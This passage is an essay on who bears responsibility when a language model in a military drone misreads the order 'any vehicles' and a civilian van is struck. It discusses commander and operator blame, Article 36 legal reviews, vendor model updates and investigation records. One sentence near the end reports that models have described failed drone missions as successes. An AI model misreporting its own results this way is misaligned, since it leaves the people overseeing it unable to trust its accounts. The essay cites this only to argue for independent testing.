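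Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that Sparrow's argument underestimates commanders, who can be responsible for what their forces do because they are in command, even if they don't choose each target. One can add that commanders needn't predict a particular error to know that errors will happen. If tests show that a model misreads one order in 25, a commander who uses it near a village has knowingly accepted that risk for the people who live there.

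Himmelreich's reply works less well if the commander doesn't know that "any vehicles" produces a longer target list than "enemy vehicles". Even so, the commander could have asked for the list or kept the drone away from the village. The commander is therefore responsible for a careless decision, which is less serious than deliberately killing a civilian. Sparrow's supporters may find that inadequate, but a gun crew that is careless with a map bears the same lesser responsibility.

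In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead think the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, which they say requires public regulation of its design. A bridge built to a sensible safety standard may still collapse in a freak storm without anyone deserving blame. The same could be true of the van only if someone had set an acceptable error rate for spoken orders and tested the system against it. No public standard of that kind exists.

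Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The claim is too strong for states, which are responsible for their armed forces however badly those forces control their weapons, but it is more convincing for individuals. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand the system and accept responsibility for it, which would establish before launch who is accountable.

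### The nearest human

The opposite danger is that the operator takes all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where confusing instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes.

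In a more recent case, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The engineers who relied on one bored person to catch the software's errors were also at fault.

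The van's operator is in a similar position but is less personally at fault. The integrator chose the word "vehicles" for the screen, and the army set the pace of work. But the operator pressed "confirm", which is the easiest fact in the case to prove.

### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

A legal review could have exposed the problem before the drone entered service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. The United States isn't a party but conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

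Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing order B only in areas without civilian traffic. Such a condition would also help decide who is to blame for the attack on the van. If the commander ignored it, the fault is largely the commander's. If nobody reviewed the weapon, the state had already failed before the operator gave the order.

Like readers of the Geneva report, reviewers must ask whether the language model is part of the weapon. Buchan's test is whether a component is integral to the weapon. He treats Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a target to attacking it. A model that interprets order B is at the start of a similar chain.

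The model would probably be a "means of warfare" even if an army calls it a separate planning tool, because the term covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Lavender in this category. Israel used Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and human analysts then checked its suggestions. A model that sets a drone's target list affects attacks more directly than Lavender did.

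The classification matters more in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Buchan quotes a 1979 US Army definition that covers only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A language model has no such effect, so a lawyer applying that definition could leave the model out of the review.

A review that includes the model can still be inadequate. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that the companies hold much of the information a review needs and may keep it secret for commercial reasons. Good test results can also mislead. Buchan warns that if the results can't be explained, a system's compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". A drone that complied when tested only among army trucks would be an example.

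### When the vendor updates the model

Suppose the reviewers did test order B, and the model listed only military vehicles. The vendor then released a new version that also listed vans. Whether the review still holds depends on how important the change is.

Buchan thinks a weapon becomes "new" again after a material change, such as modifying defensive software so that it can attack an enemy's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel doesn't count. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert guide to the law of cyber operations, draws a similar line between significant and minor changes, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*. The institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that under US Army rules, the original legal opinion on a weapon is no longer valid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes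 its intended use or expected effects.

According to a United Nations transcript of the Geneva experts' discussion of the same problem, Britain wanted further reviews for changes with a "material" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, and the chair used "material" throughout his 3 September draft because he found "substantially" too ambiguous. Turkey holds that the report only restates each state's existing duties. That would apply to these reviews too, so armies may not all have the same duty to carry them out.

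By any of these standards, adding vans to the target list is a material change, but nobody knows about it until someone tests the new version. The vendor's release notes may mention better coding and faster answers but not this change, since the vendor has no reason to check which targets the word "vehicles" covers in a drone order. An army could run its recorded test orders through both versions and compare the resulting areas, target lists and numbers of attacks. Any difference in who or what the drone may hit would require a new review.

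Those recorded orders have to come from every region where the army uses the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeated tuning for one environment can make a model worse in others. An update that handles orders well in a European forest may do badly in a desert town.

Armies will also want updates quickly. The Lieber Institute article on tactical reviews describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that recognition software no longer identifies them. An army might need a correction within hours, but the US Army's reviews go through a central office. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, the military lawyers who wrote the article, suggest that headquarters could approve a base system and let lawyers closer to the front review modifications.

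That could work for the tanks, because the lawyers would know what had changed and why. It is riskier for a new version of a general-purpose model, which may have changed in thousands of ways. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge for such reviews. Local lawyers could reasonably approve a new list of target types that ordinary code enforces, while headquarters reviews any new language model.

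### What an investigator would need

Nobody can assign blame without reconstructing how "any vehicles" led to the attack on the van. The GGE on LAWS draft from December 2025 called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations but didn't specify any records. At the September session, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how the weapon had functioned.

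The sentence probably didn't make it into the report. The next day, the chair cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence so that it wouldn't interfere in states' internal matters. Britain had also questioned the word "traceable", which it took to mean that the data and logic behind a system's output could be reconstructed. It thought "explainability" would cover this. But explainability wouldn't be enough in the case of the van, because a general explanation of how a model interprets "vehicles" doesn't show which list it produced that afternoon.

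| Record | What it could reveal about the van | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcript of the order | Whether speech recognition changed a word | The operator's unit |
| The full prompt, with map data and engineers' instructions | Whether anyone had defined "vehicle" for the model | The integrator or the army |
| The exact model version and settings | Whether the legal review covered this version | The army, or the vendor of a hosted model |
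| The model's output and the plan after the safety checks | Whether the model or a default added vans | The integrator's software |
| The readback as displayed, the time spent on it and the response | Whether the operator could have noticed the mistake | The operator's unit |
| The confirmed mission parameters and any later changes | Whether software changed the limits during the flight | The operator's unit and the drone |
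| The drone's images, labels and times | Whether the drone took the van for an army truck | The drone, unless it sent them before impact |

The last record is the easiest to lose, because the explosion destroys the drone and jamming may have stopped it from sending anything. The others mostly exist before take-off, so a unit can store them on the ground. Times matter as much as images, because a vehicle's use can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. If the plumber's van had carried soldiers that morning, an old picture might explain why someone considered it a target.

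Investigators could also give the same order to the same model a hundred times to see how often it includes vans. A single repetition would prove little, because a language model may produce different plans from identical words. This test is possible only if the vendor has kept the old version of the model, so an army that uses a hosted model should require the vendor by contract to keep old versions. The model's own explanation of why it included the van can't replace the test, since models have reported failed drone missions as successes.

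The record of the readback should include the image on the operator's screen. A log that contains only "operator confirmed, 14:03" makes the operator look responsible for everything. With the image, an investigator can see that the operator approved a map and the word "vehicles" but was never shown the list that included vans.
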